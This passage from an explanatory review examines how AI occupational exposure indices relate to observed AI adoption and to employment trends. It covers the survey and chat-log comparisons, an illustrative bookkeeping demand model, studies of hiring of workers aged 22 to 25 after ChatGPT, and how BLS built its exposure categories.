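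Alpha probably does so badly because its labels are unreliable and because the tools people use now can do much of what the 2023 rubric left to extra software. A test by Mouchel and colleagues also suggests that the distinction between E1 and E2 carries little information. Among tasks that GPT-4 had put in either group, the label predicted whether people used Claude for the task barely better than chance (0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The new ratings scored 0.64 to 0.67.

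AIOE ranks first even though its formula does not measure how well any AI system works. The share of a job that consists of thinking and perceiving was enough to predict adoption slightly better than thousands of separate judgments about tasks.

These results are more favorable than those of an earlier comparison. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* combined five indices and found a rank correlation of only 0.28 with adoption in the 2024 round of the same survey. Small samples may explain part of the difference. Bick and colleagues reduced noise by pooling four waves, leaving out occupations with fewer than 20 respondents and giving larger occupations more weight.

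Even a good occupational score is a weak predictor of whether an individual worker uses AI. A worker's occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in who uses AI, and zeta explains about 8%. In most occupations, some people use AI and many of their colleagues do not.

Zeta's largest errors follow a rough pattern. Clerical workers use AI much less than it predicts. Among medical secretaries the predicted share is 61% and the actual share is 17%, and among receptionists the figures are 54% and 8%. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold these workers back. Workers with more freedom to organize their own work tend to use AI more than predicted. The actual share is 71% among special education teachers, against a prediction of 39%, and 80% among chief executives, against 52%. Bick and colleagues' shorter St. Louis Fed column, *What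 Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), adds that hands-on jobs such as machine repair also involve finding information, planning and communicating.

The survey did not test these explanations, and not every case fits them. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers had an adoption rate of 49% against a predicted 21%, though few people would call their work especially autonomous. Some of the odd results may be noise, since an adoption rate from only 20 respondents has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

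A mismatch between an occupation's exposure score and its workers' use of AI does not prove that the score is wrong. A clinic may forbid its secretaries to use a tool that would suit their tasks, and a construction equipment operator who asks a chatbot for directions counts as a user even if AI could not halve the time of any major task. Low use among clerical workers still matters a great deal for a forecast, because they are prominent among the occupations with high exposure, and AI cannot displace them through tools that their employers do not use.

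### Surveys and chat logs

AI companies' records of conversations are the main alternative to surveys, but Bick and colleagues argue that these records are a poor guide to occupations. They compared their survey with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4 across tasks.

They attribute much of the disagreement to how the companies classify chats. A classifier has the text of a chat but usually not the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to tighten a paragraph in a brief, the classifier may label the chat "Edit written materials or documents" instead of drafting legal documents. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under that editing task, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. The ten most common tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in the chat data but 22% in the survey. Chat logs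 also contain no information about people who don't use AI, so researchers can't calculate an adoption rate from them.

This criticism also applies to indices that rely on such logs, including Anthropic's observed exposure and the version of their index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use. The Claude data also can't show whether an E0 label in the 2023 ratings was wrong, because Anthropic counts use only for tasks that GPT-4 had labeled E1 or E2.

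Survey respondents may not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. The survey also covers only ten activities per occupation, and its task-level answers record whether someone regularly uses AI for an activity, not how much of the work AI does.

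## Going from exposure to a forecast of jobs

People often read a high exposure score as a prediction of job losses. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) include the complaint that economists "habitually equate" AI exposure with job loss. Felten et al., Eloundou et al. and Webb, who built the three main indices, are more careful. The first two leave open whether AI will replace workers or help them. Webb assumes that AI replaces workers in individual tasks, but allows that demand for an occupation could still rise.

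The workers who lose their jobs may not be the exposed ones. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, describe a firm with one high-skilled worker and two low-skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives that person some of the low-skilled work and lays off a low-skilled worker, who was less exposed to AI.

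### The same exposure can add jobs or remove them

Suppose AI could speed up tasks that fill 40% of bookkeepers' working time. If bookkeepers use it for half of those tasks, or 20% of their time, and it halves the time those tasks take, each set of accounts needs 10% less labor.

What happens to jobs depends on how many more accounts clients want. Assume that AI is free, wages stay the same, labor is a bookkeeping firm's only cost, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. The price then also falls to 0.9 times its old level. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Sales grow to 0.9⁻ᵉ times their old level, and employment becomes

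0.9 × 0.9⁻ᵉ = 0.9¹⁻ᵉ

The table shows the change in employment for this occupation and for one with twice the exposure.

| Price elasticity of demand | 40% of time exposed | 80% of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.1% | −10.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +5.4% | +11.8% |

The elasticity determines whether the number of jobs rises or falls, and no exposure index contains one. The exposure score helps determine the size of the change, which also depends on adoption. If bookkeepers used AI for all of their exposed time, the figures in the 40% column would match those in the 80% column.

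The result also depends on how much prices fall. If firms kept the saving as profit, the price would not change and employment would drop by 10%. Many bookkeepers also work for companies that sell something other than bookkeeping. If their pay made up a fifth of a product's cost, the saving would lower its price by only 2%, and bookkeeping jobs would fall by about 7% even at an elasticity of 1.5. Lower labor costs are therefore more likely to protect jobs in an occupation when that labor makes up most of what customers pay for.

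### Exposure spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few

An occupation's average score also leaves out how exposure is spread over its tasks. Two jobs could each have five tasks of equal length and an average exposure of 0.4. In one, AI can do 40% of every task. In the other, it can do two tasks completely and cannot help with the other three, so the worker can spend the freed time on those three.

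*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this difference matters. It uses the resumes of employees who build AI systems to identify what each firm used AI for between 2010 and 2023. It then compares those uses with O\*NET tasks to measure each occupation's exposure within each firm.

Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. To deal with this, Hampole and colleagues used the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI specialists. Those firms could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons largely unrelated to their growth prospects.

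A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. An equal increase in how concentrated the exposure was raised the share by about 7.5%. Two occupations with the same average exposure can therefore have quite different job prospects if their exposure is not equally concentrated.

Hampole and colleagues found that firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining losses. Within firms, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed occupations. With firm growth included, their share of total employment rose slightly. Food preparation workers had little exposure but still lost share because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

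These data mostly predate generative AI and leave out firms that bought their AI systems from other companies. A general-purpose chatbot can help with many parts of an office job, so it may spread exposure more evenly across tasks than the specialized systems in the study. If so, workers would have fewer unexposed tasks to move to.

### Observed exposure

Anthropic's observed exposure tries to get closer to displacement by adding evidence of use. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculate it in four steps:

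1. Keep the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' ratings mark as feasible for a language model, with or without extra software.
2. Count a task as covered only if enough work-related use of it appears in Claude data from August and November 2025.
3. Give full weight to fully automated use and half weight to augmentation.
4. Average the results over the occupation, weighting each task by the time it takes.

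The lease administrator from earlier had an exposure of 0.6. Suppose administrators use Claude only to help them draft leases. Drafting takes half their time and gets half weight, so observed exposure is 0.25. If companies automated the drafting completely, observed exposure would be 0.5.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooking and bartending. Computer and mathematical occupations average 33% on observed exposure, compared with 94% on beta.

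The filter from the 2023 ratings removes little, since tasks rated infeasible account for only 3% of Claude use. But it gives a score of zero to any task that has become feasible since then, however often people use Claude for it. Tasks that people do only with ChatGPT or another company's model can also score zero.

The half weight for augmentation is an assumption about which kind of use eliminates jobs. In the bookkeeping example, AI only helped the bookkeepers, and employment still fell when demand responded weakly. Massenkoff and McCrory report that other reasonable weights and thresholds hardly change the ranking of occupations, but that doesn't show that any of the rankings predicts job losses.

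As a check, observed exposure was compared with the BLS employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of additional exposure. At that rate, programmers, whose observed exposure is 75%, would have 4.5 points less growth over the decade than an occupation with no exposure. Beta alone had no such relationship with the projections.

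Massenkoff and McCrory call the match between their exposure measure and official job projections "some validation," but the projections are forecasts too. Agreement between two forecasts doesn't show that either is right, especially if both reflect the same beliefs about which jobs technology threatens. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that past official projections added little to a simple extension of existing trends. The match could therefore mean that people use Claude most in occupations that were already growing slowly.

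### Unemployment and hiring after ChatGPT

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared the scores with unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers has not risen detectably faster than among workers with zero exposure. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. The result rules out a white-collar version of the Great Recession, which would have doubled the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%, but not effects too small for their method to detect.

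One study found a possible effect on hiring. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting a new job in a highly exposed occupation has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The drop is barely statistically significant, and there was no drop among workers over 25.

Two other lines of research seem to disagree more sharply. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track millions of workers in records from the payroll company ADP and find a large employment gap among young workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag look for signs of disruption with five exposure measures and find almost none. *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), repeats their main comparison with newer data.

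| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, November 2025 | ADP payrolls to September 2025 | Ages 22–25, more and less exposed occupations, adjusted for changes at each firm | Employment 16% lower in exposed occupations |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2026 | ADP payrolls to June 2026 | Ages 22–25, top two fifths of exposure and bottom three fifths, unadjusted | Employment 19% lower in exposed occupations |
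| Eckhardt and Goldschlag, August 2025 | Current Population Survey to early 2025 | All ages, top and bottom fifth of AIOE | Unemployment up 0.30 points (most exposed) and 0.94 points (least exposed) |
| SIEPR | Current Population Survey to 2026 | Same | Unemployment up 0.77 and 0.85 points |
| Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026 | Current Population Survey | Ages 22–25, top quarter of observed exposure and zero exposure | 14% fewer job starts in exposed occupations |

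Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. The November 2025 version got its 16% from a regression, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much the gap grew. Calculated the newer way, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs at a higher rate than before. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the data exclude bonuses and stock, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

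They also used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to separate automation from augmentation. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation and had no clear relationship with augmentation. Among workers aged 41 to 49, more augmentation was associated with about 2% higher employment. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners and helping experienced workers. But the classification comes from chat logs, which Bick and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what people in each occupation do.

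### Why the studies differ

The choice of exposure index explains little of the disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used GPT-4's beta ratings, but young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13% when they used AIOE and four other measures instead. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's results were also broadly similar across their five measures, and the largest relative rise in unemployment they found was about 0.3 percentage points.

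Age explains much more, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely moves the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study by Atkinson and Yamco (2026), also found the link between high exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

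Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked at young workers separately and found unemployment rising slowly among both the exposed and the unexposed. However, the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who waited tables in college and can't find work as a programmer counts as an unemployed waiter, in a low-exposure occupation. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, a problem that Ozimek and Goldschlag raise in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*. Unemployment rates are therefore a poor test for a slowdown in entry-level hiring.

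The payroll sample may exaggerate the gap. It overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it follows only firms that stayed in the data throughout. In this sample, employment of young workers grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the difference was 2 points and not statistically significant.

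The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where one shows a gap of 23 points and the other a gap of 21. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration. Changes in the survey's population weights account for part of the difference. Some young workers may also have found exposed jobs at new or small firms outside the payroll sample.

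The estimate also depends on the comparison group, because exposed occupations employ far more college graduates. In the payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 points through June 2026, but 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is the better estimate if the pandemic harmed recent graduates' education, or if demand for them fell for some other reason unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge taught in college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

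### Trends that began before ChatGPT

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that higher interest rates explain the decline better than AI does. They found that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall in young workers' employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganized their work around AI.

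A general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop hiring for a year without laying anyone off. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups keep their size because younger colleagues move up into them. In line with a general slowdown in hiring, postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

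Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that their estimate barely changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. This control is imperfect because it relies on responses to rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Their evidence on timing is stronger. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on their peers early in the pandemic and have lost about 30 since. That loss reversed the earlier gain and left them about 17 points below their relative position before the pandemic. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked.

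Government data point to a mixture of causes. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau paper, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025 to interest rate shocks. But it also finds that hiring of young workers fell suddenly, compared with older workers in the same industries, when ChatGPT came out. That seems too early for AI to have replaced many people, although some employers may have hired less in anticipation. SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls, the declines became notable only in 2024, when AI was a more plausible cause.

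AI exposure scores have been better at identifying where hiring of young people would weaken after 2022 than Blinder's scores were at identifying job losses from offshoring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect, and the jobs with high exposure scores tend to be desk jobs and graduate jobs, which other shocks also affect.

### The official exposure categories

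The categories that BLS published in August 2026 combine five indices. Three estimate what AI could do: AIOE, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and a similar set that Eisfeldt and co-authors produced with GPT-3.5. The other two, observed exposure and an index that Microsoft researchers built from Copilot conversations, are based on records of AI use.

BLS converts each index to percentile ranks, then takes the median of the three capability estimates and the median of the two measures of use. An occupation with capability ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and use ranks of 0.7 and 0.5 would get medians of 0.8 and 0.6. A clustering algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

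Using medians keeps one unusual index from determining an occupation's category, but the five sources are not independent. Eisfeldt and co-authors used the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings also serve as a filter in observed exposure. If the two sets of rubric-based ratings give an occupation similar ranks, the median of the three capability measures will be close to those ranks, whatever the occupation's AIOE rank. All three measures also assume AI no more advanced than that of mid-2023.

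BLS intends the categories to help people plan their careers, not to forecast employment, wages or adoption. An occupation in the "very high" category may still grow, and one in the "low" category is not necessarily safe from future technology.
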